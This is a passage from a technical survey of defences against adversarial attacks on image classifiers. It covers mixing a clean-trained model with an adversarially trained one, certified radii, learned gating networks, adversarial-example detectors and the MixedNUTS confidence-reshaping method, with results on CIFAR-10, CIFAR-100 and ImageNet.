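The proof assumes nothing about the clean-data model except that its outputs are probabilities, so a designer can replace that model with a more accurate one without weakening the guarantee. It also assumes nothing about the attacker's method, so the guarantee covers adaptive attacks too, as long as the altered input stays within the radius.

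The guarantee protects the attack-data model's prediction whether or not it is correct. If the attack-data model classifies a clean picture of a deer as a horse with a margin above (1 − α)/α, no clean-data model can correct the error. Raising α to protect more of the correct predictions therefore also protects more of the wrong ones.

A lower threshold would require knowing more about the clean-data model, because at any smaller margin that model could put all its probability on the runner-up and overturn the answer. A real attack may be less damaging. Suppose α is 0.7 and the attack-data model gives an attacked picture 0.55 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.02 for frog. Its margin of 0.20 is below the required 0.43. If the clean-data model is certain of "dog", the mixture gives dog 0.55 and cat 0.39, and the answer changes. If it is certain of "frog", the mixture gives frog 0.31 and cat still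 wins.

### From a margin to a certified radius

The lemma needs the margin at every point within the radius, and nobody can check them all one by one. For some models a designer can instead calculate how fast the margin can shrink. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest rate at which its output can change per unit of distance in its input. If the attack-data model's probabilities for classes y and i have constants L_y and L_i, the lead of y over i can fall by at most L_y + L_i per unit of distance. The mixture is then certain to keep its answer for every alteration up to this size:

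r = min over i ≠ y of [ (lead of y over i at x) − (1 − α)/α ] / ( L_y + L_i )

The numerator is the part of the lead that the model can lose without changing its prediction. With a lead of 0.9 over every other class, constants of 4, and distance measured as the largest change to any colour value, the certified radius is 0.113 at α = 1. It falls to 0.081 at α = 0.8 and to 0.029 at α = 0.6, which is just below the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). Below about α = 0.53, there is no certified radius.

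When α is below 1/2, the mixture has no certified radius, however confident the attack-data model is, because the required margin would exceed 1, the largest margin possible. The clean-data model then has more than half of the total weight, so an attack that fools it completely can put more than half of the mixture's probability on one wrong class, leaving less than half for the right one. A mixture with α = 0.4 may still withstand particular attacks, but only if they fail to fool the clean-data model thoroughly.

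Finding the Lipschitz constants is the hard part. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid upper limit, but the limit is usually so high that the certified radius is tiny. Developers who want useful certificates build networks whose constant is low by design and train them to produce large margins. Such a network can certify its answer in a single pass. Without a known constant, a large margin is not evidence of robustness. In one example that Brau and colleagues plot, an ordinary network's logit margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same picture.

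This restricts the choice of attack-data model. The standard attention layer, the central component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older type of image model. The very robust vision transformer of Wu and colleagues could be used in a pair, but this formula would give it no certificate.

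Bai and colleagues argue the formula still helps explain why ordinary adversarially trained networks work well in a mixture. They used PGD to estimate a local constant around each test picture for a TRADES network. The estimates averaged 3.99, which means that a class probability changes by at most about 0.125 within the usual budget. I would not rely on that number, because PGD can miss the worst change, and an estimate that is too low makes the radius too large.

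It is also an average over all ten classes, most of whose outputs barely change, while the margin depends on the two that change most. The same network's accuracy falls from 84.92% on clean pictures to 53.09% under AutoAttack, so an alteration within the budget eliminates the margin for nearly a third of the test pictures.

Certificates are firmer for randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and averages the results. The averaging itself fixes the Lipschitz constant, whatever network lies underneath. It also allows a tighter formula, for distances measured as the square root of the summed squared changes:

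r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹( α·h_y ) − Φ⁻¹( α·h_j + 1 − α ) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, j is the runner-up class, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. The two quantities in the inner brackets are the mixture's probabilities for y and j in the worst case, when the clean-data model assigns probability 0 to y and 1 to j. With σ = 0.5 and smoothed probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03, the radius is 0.88 for the smoothed model alone and 0.37 for a mixture with α = 0.8.

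Bai and colleagues compared a smoothed model alone with a mixture of the same clean accuracy. The mixture combined a clean-data model with 97.25% accuracy and a smoothed model that used more noise. Under the general Lipschitz formula, the mixture certified more pictures at large radii and fewer at small ones. Under the tighter formula, the smoothed model alone certified more pictures. Bai and colleagues' explanation is that smoothed models are often right but unsure at large radii, which leaves them little margin. The case for mixing therefore rests much more on measured accuracy under attack than on certificates.

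### What a fixed mixture can and cannot gain

The margin lemma gives a better result than averaging the two models' Lipschitz constants, because it ignores how fast the clean-data model's probabilities change and uses only the fact that they stay between 0 and 1. The Lipschitz constant of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the constants, so according to *The robust way to stack and bag* (2022), a designer who cares only about robustness should give all the weight to the network with the lowest constant. A clean-data model with a constant of 10,000 would add 100 to that bound even with a weight of 1%.

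The advice itself is sound for the pair. When the attack targets the whole mixture, attacked accuracy rises with α, so each reduction in α below 1 trades some robustness for clean accuracy. *Certifying ensembles* gives conditions under which a combination of robust classifiers is more robust than any of its members, but a pair contains only one robust classifier.

### The CIFAR-10 pair

How good the exchange is depends on when the attack-data model is confident. Bai and colleagues measured this on their earlier CIFAR-10 pair, with clean accuracies of 95.28% and 83.53%. Both networks have the same 18-layer design, ResNet-18. Under 20-step PGD, the clean-data model's accuracy fell to 0.10% and the attack-data model's to 44.17%. Their average confidence margins were:

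| Model | Clean, right | Clean, wrong | PGD, right | PGD, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-data | 0.982 | 0.698 | 0.602 | 0.998 |
| Attack-data | 0.854 | 0.434 | 0.768 | 0.635 |

The clean-data model is more confident on attacked pictures it gets wrong than on clean pictures it gets right, so its confidence can't be used to tell whether an attack has succeeded. The attack-data model's confidence is more useful. Its margin averages 0.768 on the attacked pictures it gets right, where its answer should override the clean-data model's, and only 0.434 on the clean pictures it gets wrong, where it should not. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in many published robust models and reshaped the confidences to strengthen it.

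We can illustrate what this means for α by treating each picture as a choice between the right class and one wrong class, and giving each model its average margin.

Consider a clean picture that only the clean-data model gets right. That model favours the right class by 0.982, and the attack-data model favours the wrong one by 0.434. The mixture is right if

(1 − α) · 0.982 > α · 0.434

which holds when α is below 0.982 / (0.982 + 0.434), or about 0.69.

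Now take an attacked picture that only the attack-data model gets right, by 0.768, while the clean-data model favours the wrong class by 0.998. The mixture is right if

α · 0.768 > (1 − α) · 0.998

which holds when α is above 0.998 / (0.998 + 0.768), or about 0.57. Any weight between 0.57 and 0.69 gets both pictures right. The table gives the mixture's lead for the right class at three settings:

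| α | Clean picture | Attacked picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.27 | −0.12 |
| 0.6 | +0.13 | +0.06 |
| 0.8 | −0.15 | +0.41 |

If the attack-data model were equally confident in both situations, almost no fixed weight would classify both pictures correctly, and adjusting the weight could only correct one by getting the other wrong.

### What the averages hide

Real pictures vary widely around these averages, and many fall outside the window. If the attack-data model gets an attacked picture right by only 0.2, the combined model classifies it correctly only when α is above 0.83. If the attack-data model gets a clean picture wrong by 0.8, α must be below 0.55. No fixed α works for both pictures, and α = 0.6 fails on both.

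The spread of the attack-data model's margins is partly favourable. For attacked pictures that it gets right, the median margin is 0.933, well above the average, so most of these answers are very confident and a minority of narrow ones pull the average down. For clean pictures that it gets wrong, the median is 0.378, somewhat below the average. Using the medians instead of the model's averages widens the window to between 0.52 and 0.72.

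The example is also harsher than a real attack in one respect, because its margins under PGD come from attacking each model separately. An attacker facing the mixture has to find a single alteration that works against both models, and the one that fools the clean-data model most may leave the attack-data model with a margin larger than 0.768.

When Bai and colleagues varied α and attacked the whole mixture with 20-step PGD, attacked accuracy was close to zero for low values and rose steeply around 0.5 to more than 30%, about two-thirds of what the attack-data model achieves alone. Clean accuracy fell much more slowly beyond that point. They also tried attacks computed on either model alone, but above α = 0.55 neither reduced accuracy more than the attack on the whole mixture. If either had, it would have suggested that the mixture's own gradients were a poor guide for constructing attacks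 and that its robustness had been overestimated.

The clean-data model is nearly always close to certain, so a fixed weight works as a cut-off on the attack-data model's margin. When the two models disagree, the mixture roughly follows the attack-data model if its margin is above (1 − α)/α and the clean-data model otherwise. At α = 0.6 the cut-off is 0.67.

The right cut-off depends on how confident the attack-data model tends to be, so a good α for one pair may be a bad one for another. Bai and colleagues let the weight vary by input for a much stronger CIFAR-10 pair, but kept it between 0.96 and 1. Even the lowest of these weights puts the cut-off at only 0.04. The attack-data model in that pair was trained with TRADES, whose penalty on changes in the probabilities probably discourages large margins. Bai and colleagues had also rescaled the models' outputs, which shifts the useful range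 of α again. A designer therefore has to choose α for each pair, using held-out data that is both clean and attacked.

### Comparison with TRADES

TRADES uses β to set the balance between clean and attacked accuracy, so it is the natural comparison for a fixed mixture. Bai and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 using WideResNet-34-10, a large network. They took the published TRADES model with β = 6 and trained three more, with β at 0 (ordinary training), 0.1 and 0.3. They then built mixtures using the β = 0 network as the clean-data model and the β = 6 network as the attack-data model, and tested everything with 20-step PGD.

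On a plot of attacked accuracy against clean accuracy, the two curves meet at the ends, where the mixture is one of the TRADES networks. Between the ends, the mixture's curve is well above the other. At a clean accuracy of about 92.5%, the mixture had an attacked accuracy of about 50%. As a rough comparison, the smaller TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues trained with β = 0.1 had a clean accuracy of 91.3% and an attacked accuracy of 26.5%.

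Training with a low β makes a single network slightly robust everywhere, but an attacker with the full budget can overcome that on most pictures. The mixture keeps a fully robust network and changes its predictions mainly where that network's confidence is low.

Two other training methods came closer. Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training, which gives each training picture its own attack budget, reached 89.19% accuracy on clean pictures and 53.73% on attacked ones, which lies on the mixture's curve. Properly Learned Smoothening, which averages a network's parameters during training and softens its outputs, did about as well. Each method yields a single balance between clean and attacked accuracy, while the mixture offers the whole curve from two trained networks.

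The mixture has an advantage in this comparison because it runs two large networks on every picture and its rivals run one. A stricter test would give TRADES a network that takes twice the computation. The comparison also used the PGD attack, and the stronger AutoAttack could lower both curves by different amounts.

The mixture can also improve without any adversarial training. When Bai and colleagues replaced the β = 0 network with ConvNeXt-T, a more accurate ordinary network of similar size, the whole trade-off improved. A better clean-data model is right more often when its prediction overrides the attack-data model's, and the margin lemma still holds for the new model.

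## Learning the weight for each input

A fixed weight fails when one picture needs α above 0.83 and another needs it below 0.55. A system that used 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second would get both right. Bai and colleagues built such a system, called adaptive smoothing, in which a gate computes a separate weight α(x) for each input x.

### What a perfect gate could achieve

They proved that some gate makes the combined system correct whenever at least one of the two models is correct. Besides some technical assumptions, the proof requires that no input lies within the attack budget of two pictures with different labels. Differently labelled pictures must therefore be more than twice the budget apart. CIFAR-10 appears to meet this condition, since the closest such pictures that Yang and colleagues found were nearly seven times the budget apart.

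The proof simply writes the gate down:

α(x) = 0 if the clean-data model classifies x correctly, and 1 otherwise

When α is 0, the system gives the clean-data model's answer, which is correct by definition. When α is 1, the clean-data model is wrong, and the system gives the attack-data model's answer, the only one of the two that can be correct. The condition on distances ensures that every altered input has only one correct label, so the definition never requires α to be both 0 and 1 for the same input.

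With this gate, an attacker would have to find one alteration that fools both models. If the clean-data model had 95.28% clean accuracy and the attack-data model had 53.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, the system would match or exceed both figures.

The theorem is little help in building a gate, because computing this α requires the true label, which the system is supposed to predict. With two classes, the gate in the proof would amount to a perfect classifier, since reversing the clean-data model's answer whenever α was 1 would always give the true label without the attack-data model. Learning that gate is therefore as hard as the original problem. With ten classes, the gate no longer reveals the label, but it still identifies every mistake the clean-data model makes. The theorem also doesn't establish that a network of reasonable size could represent such a function or that training would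 find it.

A real gate has to set α from signs of manipulation in the input, but it can be less exact than the gate in the proof. A constant weight already classifies many images correctly, so a gate is useful if it moves α in the right direction often enough.

### From a detector to a gate

The gate's design comes from a detector of adversarial examples. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, reaching 91.3% accuracy on clean pictures, and then froze its parameters. They made an adversarial version of every training picture, labelled the originals 0 and the altered copies 1, and trained a small second network to tell them apart. This detector takes its input from an intermediate layer of the frozen classifier and outputs the probability that the picture is adversarial.

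The detector worked well even though people couldn't see the alterations. On an equal mixture of original and altered pictures, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, it was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%. For attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 10%, the detector was right more than 90% of the time.

For most attacks, the detector worked best when attached to a middle layer of the classifier. The features there are more abstract than raw colour values but still record where in the picture each pattern occurs.

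Metzen and colleagues suggest that detection is possible because the alterations follow regular patterns. An attack pushes a picture away from ordinary pictures and towards a nearby class boundary, and a detector can learn to recognise movement in those directions. In line with this, detectors often recognised attacks similar to those in their training data. A detector trained on small alterations also recognised larger ones made by the same method, but one trained on large alterations did poorly on small ones.

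They also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and maximises a blend of two losses:

(1 − σ) · J_classifier + σ · J_detector

With a larger σ, the attacker puts more effort into making the picture look unaltered. At σ = 0.3 and 0.4, detection fell almost to chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. The researchers then trained the detector on attacks of this kind, choosing σ at random and recomputing the attacks as the detector changed. The new detector was right more than 70% of the time at every σ they tried. In these tests the attacker could change each colour value by only one step out of 255, an eighth of the usual limit.

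A detector can only raise an alarm, and Metzen and colleagues propose that the system then ask a person to step in. That becomes impractical when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 pictures have been altered, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the altered pictures and 90% of the clean ones. It flags 90 altered pictures and 990 clean ones, so 11 out of 12 alarms are false.

A gate can tolerate false alarms much better. Sending 990 clean pictures to an attack-data model with 84.92% clean accuracy, instead of a clean-data model with 95.28%, adds only about 100 errors. A missed attack is more serious because the clean-data model gets almost every attacked picture wrong, so a gate should favour the attack-data model when it is unclear whether a picture has been attacked.

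### How the gate computes the weight

Bai and colleagues start with two finished models and freeze both. For pairs of ResNets, a common family of image networks made of four main blocks, the system processes a picture as follows:

1. The picture goes through both models, and each produces its class probabilities.
2. The gate receives the signals from the first convolutional layer of both models, joined into one input. These are early features, such as edges and small patterns.
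3. Partway through, the gate also receives the joined signals from the second main block of both models. An extra layer first compresses them to a suitable size.
4. The gate, which is itself a modified ResNet-18, reduces all this to a single number u.
5. The sigmoid function turns u into a weight: α = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).
6. The system averages the two sets of probabilities with that weight.

The sigmoid converts u into a weight α between 0 and 1, giving 0.12 for u = −2, 0.5 for u = 0 and 0.88 for u = 2. Adding a constant to u after training shifts every weight in the same direction, so the designer can still adjust the balance between clean and attacked accuracy without retraining, as with a fixed mixture.

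Metzen's detector used one classifier and one layer, while this gate uses two of each. Features from both models let the gate compare how they respond to the same picture. The second layer is a precaution against an attack that alters a picture until its features at one chosen layer match those of a different picture. A gate that used only that layer could not tell the two pictures apart.

Freezing the models preserves what each has learned and avoids distortions in their features that an attacker might exploit. But the models are still harder to replace than in a fixed mixture, because the gate has learned from the internal signals of these two networks. A designer who swaps in a better clean-data model will normally have to train a new gate.

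The gate contains no randomness, and gradients can pass through the whole system. This makes the system easier to train and lets evaluators attack the models and the gate together, which a fair test requires.

### When the clean-data model is better on an attacked picture

The gate has to detect which model an attacker has targeted as well as whether the input has been manipulated, because the attack-data model is the wrong choice when the attacker has aimed only at that model. The two networks have different weaknesses, and an alteration computed from the gradients of one can be nearly harmless to the other. For example, an ordinary network usually still recognises a cat in a picture altered to fool its adversarially trained partner.

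To find out when each network is the better choice, Bai and colleagues used 20-step PGD to attack mixtures of two ResNet-18 networks with many different fixed weights. They then tested each network separately on the altered pictures. The attack-data model did better when the weight in the attacked mixture was at most 0.9967, and the clean-data model did better above that.

The threshold is probably so close to 1 because the clean-data model is easy to fool. Even at a weight of 1%, that model contributes to the gradient the attacker follows, and a small change to the input in the right direction is enough to change its answer. An attacker who targets the whole system will therefore usually fool the clean-data model too. The exception matters mainly when someone has prepared an attack on the attack-data model alone, for example because that model is public.

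It also means that the right weights for an altered input depend on which model the alteration was meant to fool, so training the gate to tell clean inputs from altered ones is not quite right.

### Training the gate

The gate trains on clean pictures and attacked versions of them. Bai and colleagues randomly varied the size of the alterations and the number of attack steps so that the gate would not learn to recognise only one kind of attack. They also added a randomly weighted term to the attacker's objective that rewards a low α. The gate therefore trains on pictures altered to make it favour the clean-data model, much as Metzen's hardened detector trained on pictures altered to look clean to it.

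For the most demanding version, they generated training attacks with two of AutoAttack's four methods, both refined forms of PGD. They left out the other two to save computation but used all four in testing.

Two losses are obvious candidates for training the gate. One is the ordinary cross-entropy of the combined system, J_mix. It measures what the designer wants, but it is misleading because the attack-data model does much better on its own training pictures than on new ones. Under ten-step PGD, the ResNet-18 attack-data model classified 93.01% of attacked training pictures correctly but only 45.55% of attacked test pictures. Because that model is rarely wrong during training, minimizing J_mix does little to push the gate toward a lower α.

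The effect on a single picture can be calculated. The slope of J_mix with respect to α is

(p_clean − p_attack) / p_mix

where each p is the probability given to the correct class. A positive slope means that lowering α would reduce the loss. Suppose an attack aims at the attack-data model and leaves the clean-data model at 0.99. On a training picture, the attack-data model might still give the correct class 0.93. With α at 0.5, the slope is about 0.06. On a new picture, the same model might give only 0.20, and the slope would be 1.33, more than 20 times as steep. The gate needs to learn from cases like the new picture, but its training set contains few of them.

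The other loss, J_gate, uses a target for α. The target is 0 when the clean-data model should have priority, as on a clean picture, and 1 when the attack-data model should, as on a picture altered to fool the clean-data model. J_gate is −ln(1 − α) when the target is 0 and −ln(α) when it is 1. It doesn't depend on how well the attack-data model does on a given picture, so memorised training pictures no longer distort it.

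But J_gate counts an error in α equally for every picture. The error is harmless when both models classify the picture correctly, because any weight then gives the right answer, but it can change the result when the models disagree.

The final loss therefore includes both parts and their product:

L = c₁ · J_mix + c₂ · J_gate + c₃ · J_mix · J_gate

The product is large only when the weight is far from its target and the system also does badly on the picture. For example, two pictures might both have a J_gate of 1. The mixture gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on the easy picture, so J_mix is 0.05, and a probability of 0.10 on the hard one, so J_mix is 2.30. With c₁ = 0, c₂ = 1.5 and c₃ = 0.2, the total loss is 1.51 for the easy picture and 1.96 for the hard one, so training does more to correct the weight on the hard picture.

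Those constants were the best of the 12 combinations that Bai and colleagues compared. Their best version of the three-part loss therefore has no separate J_mix term and uses J_mix only to scale the penalty on the weight.

### Results under AutoAttack

The table compares each attack-data model alone with the full system. The gates for the smaller pairs were trained on the AutoAttack methods described above. All accuracies under attack were measured with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, and the attack could use gradients through the gate.

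| Pair | Clean, attack-data model alone | Clean, with gate | Attacked, attack-data model alone | Attacked, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 84.92% | 91.51% | 53.09% | 42.78% |
| CIFAR-10, stronger | 93.25% | 95.23% | 70.69% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100, smaller | 69.17% | 80.90% | 36.98% | 32.94% |
| CIFAR-100, stronger | about 75% | 85.21% | about 43% | 38.72% |

With the smaller CIFAR-10 pair, the system classifies 659 more of the 10,000 test pictures correctly when they are clean, but 1,031 fewer when they are attacked. A perfect gate using the same two models would do much better, with at least 95.28% accuracy on clean pictures and 53.09% on attacked ones.

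With the smaller CIFAR-100 pair, the system correctly classifies 1,173 more clean pictures than the attack-data model does alone, but 404 fewer attacked ones. The pair's clean-data model, pre-trained on a much larger image collection, is 91.38% accurate on clean pictures, about 22 points more than the attack-data model. The system recovers about half of that difference and keeps almost nine-tenths of the attack-data model's accuracy on attacked pictures.

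Whether such an exchange is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If all errors are equally serious, the smaller CIFAR-10 system makes fewer errors than its attack-data model as long as fewer than 39% of inputs are attacked. For the smaller CIFAR-100 system, the limit is 74%. If an error on an attacked picture is ten times as serious as one on a clean picture, the limits drop to about 6% and 22%. Either exchange would probably be worthwhile for a photo-sorting service, but both might be unsuitable for a system that people have strong reasons to attack, especially since an attacker can keep submitting altered pictures once the method works.

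For the stronger pairs, Bai and colleagues used attack-data models trained with TRADES on large numbers of generated pictures. On CIFAR-10 the gate kept 96% of the attacked accuracy and reduced clean errors by 29%, which is only 2 points because there were few clean errors to correct. On CIFAR-100 clean accuracy rose by about 10 points and attacked accuracy fell by about 4. When they submitted the CIFAR-100 system to RobustBench, only its own attack-data model had higher attacked accuracy, and its clean accuracy was 10 points above that of any other listed model.

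In these stronger systems, the gate makes small adjustments. During training, α can take any value from 0 to 1, so the simulated attacker can exploit the gate fully. In use, the designers restricted α to a narrow range, 0.96 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and either 0.84 to 0.99 or 0.815 to 0.915 on CIFAR-100. When α is 0.84, the clean-data model can change the answer only if the attack-data model's margin is below 0.19. When α is 0.99, that margin must be below 0.01. The gate therefore mostly sets how unsure the attack-data model must be before the clean-data model can change the answer.

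The narrow range also limits the damage if someone fools the gate, because the margin lemma still applies at the lowest weight in the range.

On CIFAR-10, a single network, the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, has since beaten the stronger gated pair on both clean and attacked pictures. On CIFAR-100, the pair is almost 3 points ahead of the transformer on clean pictures but more than 5 points behind on attacked ones.

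### How much the gate adds to a fixed weight

Much of the improvement in the table would come from mixing with a constant weight. To isolate the gate's contribution, Bai and colleagues adjusted several versions of a CIFAR-10 system until each had a clean accuracy of 90%, and then compared their accuracy under 20-step PGD:

| Weight | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Constant | 52.6% |
| Gate trained on J_mix alone | 54.4% |
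| Gate trained on J_gate alone | 54.5% |
| Gate trained on J_gate and the product | 55.1% |
| The same gate, with u scaled for the best result | 55.7% |

The best gate adds about 3 points. This is useful, but it requires training another network on attacks that take a lot of compute to generate, and running that network on every input.

J_mix alone did almost as well as J_gate alone, despite the argument against it, probably because the comparison corrected for its bias. A gate trained on J_mix favours the attack-data model too much, so the researchers normalised the gate's output during training and added a constant to it afterwards. The corrected gate was nearly as good as one trained on J_gate at identifying which pictures needed a higher weight. The main fault of J_mix is apparently that it sets the overall level of α too high, which a designer can fix with a single number.

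These comparisons use PGD, and a gain of 3 points might disappear under AutoAttack, which is stronger. The gated system that scored 42.78% under AutoAttack scored 56.29% under PGD with gradients through the gate. Bai and colleagues do not report the same comparison under AutoAttack.

Some evidence suggests that the AutoAttack figures are sound. If AutoAttack's random search succeeds on many pictures where its gradient-based methods fail, the gradients are probably misleading. For the stronger pairs, the random search lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

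### Gates published in 2025 and 2026

More recent designs vary in the signals they use and in whether the models stay frozen. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, used nine ResNet-18 networks, one trained on clean pictures, four on single-step attacks and four on PGD. Their gate takes the picture itself as input, passes it through four layers and outputs nine weights that add up to 1. The researchers first trained the nine networks separately, then trained them further together with the gate on batches that mixed clean and attacked pictures.

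On CIFAR-10, the system's accuracy was 91.19% on clean images and 64.2% under 100-step PGD. A single ResNet-18 trained on PGD attacks scored 87.99% and 58.05%. But a ResNet-18 with no defence kept an accuracy of 37% under this attack, while the one that Bai and colleagues tested fell to 0.10% after 20 steps at the same budget. The attack must have been much weaker than 100-step PGD normally is, so the figures can't be compared with those of other systems. Part of the gain over the single network also comes from using nine networks instead of one.

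The gate's contribution is also unclear. The joint training has no targets for the weights, and nothing in the loss keeps the clean-data network specialised in clean pictures. The nine networks could end up doing similar work, and the gate's weights would then make little difference. The system also averages logits, so one badly fooled network can determine the answer even if its weight is small.

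Other designers weight the models by a simple signal instead of training a gate. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes a defence for classifiers that developers build on a downloaded public encoder, a network that turns pictures into general-purpose features. An attacker can study the same encoder and prepare alterations that work on many such classifiers. The defence combines two adversarially fine-tuned public encoders with a third encoder that the developer trains privately on clean pictures, and it weights each branch's answer by how confident that branch is.

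This assumes that the clean-data branch becomes less confident on attacked pictures. But Bai and colleagues found that their clean-data model was most confident on attacked pictures that it got wrong. The two results are compatible because the attackers had different access. Bai's attacker computed the alteration on the clean-data model itself and could push its confidence as high as possible. In the setting of Lei and colleagues, the attacker has never seen the private encoder, and the altered picture is merely unfamiliar to that encoder. Confidence is therefore a usable signal only while the attacker has no access to the clean-data model.

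The "zero-sacrifice" in their title is true only on average. With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 by 11 methods, mean clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 93.34% to 93.57%, but it fell by 3.83 points for one method. On some other datasets it rose by 10 points or more. The private encoder trains on the developer's own pictures, which probably explains much of that gain.

Disagreement between models is another possible signal. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) uses it on graphs, which are networks of linked items such as papers that cite one another. Models that rely on different features disagree more about manipulated items than about clean ones, and the training steers items with large disagreement towards the more robust models. With a pair of image classifiers, a gate would need more than disagreement to tell attacks from clean pictures. If their clean accuracies are 95.28% and 83.53%,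 the two models must disagree on at least 11.75% of clean pictures, and the clean-data model is right in most of those cases.

A gate can also control a defence other than a second classifier. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes a switch for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. The switch adds noise to a picture before classification only if CLIP's response to strong noise is unstable, which is used as a sign of attack. Over eight datasets, CLIP alone averaged 76.1% accuracy on clean pictures and 0.01% on attacked ones. Adding noise to every picture raised accuracy under attack to about 60% but lowered clean accuracy. With the switch, the average of clean and attacked accuracy peaked at 66.6%, compared with 38% for CLIP alone. As in the pair, most of the benefit came from applying the defence selectively.

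Each of these gates is another component that an attacker can try to fool. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that the component choosing between models withstood attacks better than the models themselves. But in *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), an attack that steered the choice towards one model and fooled that model cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 to below 15%.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) went further and certified the choice. With more noise, randomized smoothing can certify larger radii but is less accurate at small radii, so the best amount of noise differs from picture to picture. The method trains one network to choose the amount and another to classify the picture, and smooths both. If the choice provably stays the same within a radius of 0.6 and the classification within 0.9, the whole system's answer is certified up to 0.6,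 the smaller of the two. Each certificate has a small probability of being wrong, and these probabilities add up.

On CIFAR-10, this method raised the number of certified pictures by 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and by 20.0% at 0.75, relative to earlier methods with variable noise. It took about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. Sun and colleagues also used it to choose among several finished smoothed classifiers.

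A gate that could hand a picture over entirely to an ordinary clean-data model would not get a certificate this way. That model has no certified radius, so the smaller of the two radii would be zero, however reliable the gate's choice. To keep a guarantee, the designer has to keep the gate's α above one half.

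## Other ways to learn the combination

A gate is an extra network to train and run, and at equal clean accuracy it raised attacked accuracy by only about 3 points over a constant weight. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai and colleagues keep α constant and change how confident the two models are. Other researchers have trained the two models together, trained each model to assess its own answers, or replaced the average with a random choice.

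### Reshaping the confidences

With a constant α, the attack-data model's answer prevails roughly when its margin exceeds a cut-off, though the exact cut-off varies with the clean-data model's confidence. MixedNUTS removes this variation by dividing the clean-data model's logits by a temperature T before softmax. As T approaches 0, the probability of the top class approaches 1 and that of every other class approaches 0. In that limit, if the clean-data model's top class is "dog" and the attack-data model's is "cat", the mixture answers "cat" exactly when the attack-data model's margin of cat over dog exceeds (1 − α)/α.

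The attack-data model's confidence is informative, so MixedNUTS keeps it and exaggerates it. The method first standardises the logits for each picture, so that their mean is 0 and their variance is 1. It adds a constant c and applies GELU, a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pulls clearly negative ones close to zero. It then raises each result to a power p, keeping the sign, and multiplies by a scale s:

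M(z) = s · sgn(v) · |v|ᵖ, where v = GELU( standardised z + c )

Suppose one picture has standardised logits of 3 for cat and −0.33 for each of nine other classes. A second has 2.2 for cat, 1.8 for dog and −0.5 for each of the other eight. With invented settings of c = −1, p = 3 and s = 0.8, the transformation does this:

| Picture | Margin before | Top two transformed logits | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
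| One class stands out | 0.73 | 6.0 and 0.0 | 0.98 |
| Two classes compete | 0.15 | 0.96 and 0.20 | 0.12 |

The transformation helps by changing how the pictures rank by margin, so that more of the attack-data model's correct answers rank above its mistakes. Widening the gap without changing the ranking would not help, because the clean-data model's vote has a fixed size and the designer could get identical answers by moving α.

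### Finding the three parameters and α

The designer wants the attack-data model to lose the argument when it misclassifies a clean picture and to win it when it classifies an attacked picture correctly. With m as its margin after the transformation, the search therefore solves:

minimise the share of clean mistakes with m ≥ (1 − α)/α

while at least a share β of correct answers under attack have m ≥ (1 − α)/α

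Bai and colleagues set β to 98.5% for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and to 99% for ImageNet. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the attack-data model on a small set of clean pictures and save the logits of those it gets wrong.
2. Attack that model once, using a version of AutoAttack that records the alteration with the smallest margin, and save the logits of the pictures it still gets right.
3. For each of 512 combinations of s, p and c, transform the saved logits and compute the margins.
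4. Find the margin q that a share β of the attacked pictures reach, and count how many clean mistakes also reach it.
5. Choose the combination with the fewest such mistakes and set α = 1/(1 + q). If q is 0.05, for example, α is 0.952.

The attack on 1,000 pictures took about an hour for CIFAR-100 and nearly three hours for ImageNet on one graphics processor. The rest took less than ten seconds on a laptop. With four numbers to set, overfitting is unlikely, though a designer should still choose them on data separate from the test set. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) is less strict, averaging the logits of two classifiers that guard a language model against misuse with a weight tuned on the test set itself.

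The search doesn't use the clean-data model, so a designer can replace that model without repeating the search. Leaving it out requires three assumptions. First, the clean-data model must be right on every clean picture that the attack-data model gets right. Second, the transformation must not change the attack-data model's top class. GELU can swap the order of two low-scoring classes, but this rarely affects the top one. Third, the attack-data model's margin must be independent of whether the clean-data model is right. This probably doesn't hold exactly, since some pictures are hard for both models.

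Under these assumptions, Bai and colleagues proved that the search maximises the system's clean accuracy while keeping a chosen level of attacked accuracy. With a β of 98.5%, an attack-data model with 70% attacked accuracy would give a system with at least 68.95%. The guarantee requires the true worst-case margins, but the algorithm only estimates them, from an attack on the model before the full transformation. On ImageNet, the system lost 0.98% of the attack-data model's attacked accuracy, just within the 1% that β allowed. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it lost about 1.9% and 2.0%, slightly more than the permitted 1.5%.

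### What reshaping gains

MixedNUTS helped most on CIFAR-100, where robust training reduces clean accuracy the most. Bai and colleagues compared it with their earlier gate on that dataset, using the same two models. They adapted AutoAttack to the system because an attack has no gradient to follow through the clean-data model when that model's vote has a fixed size.
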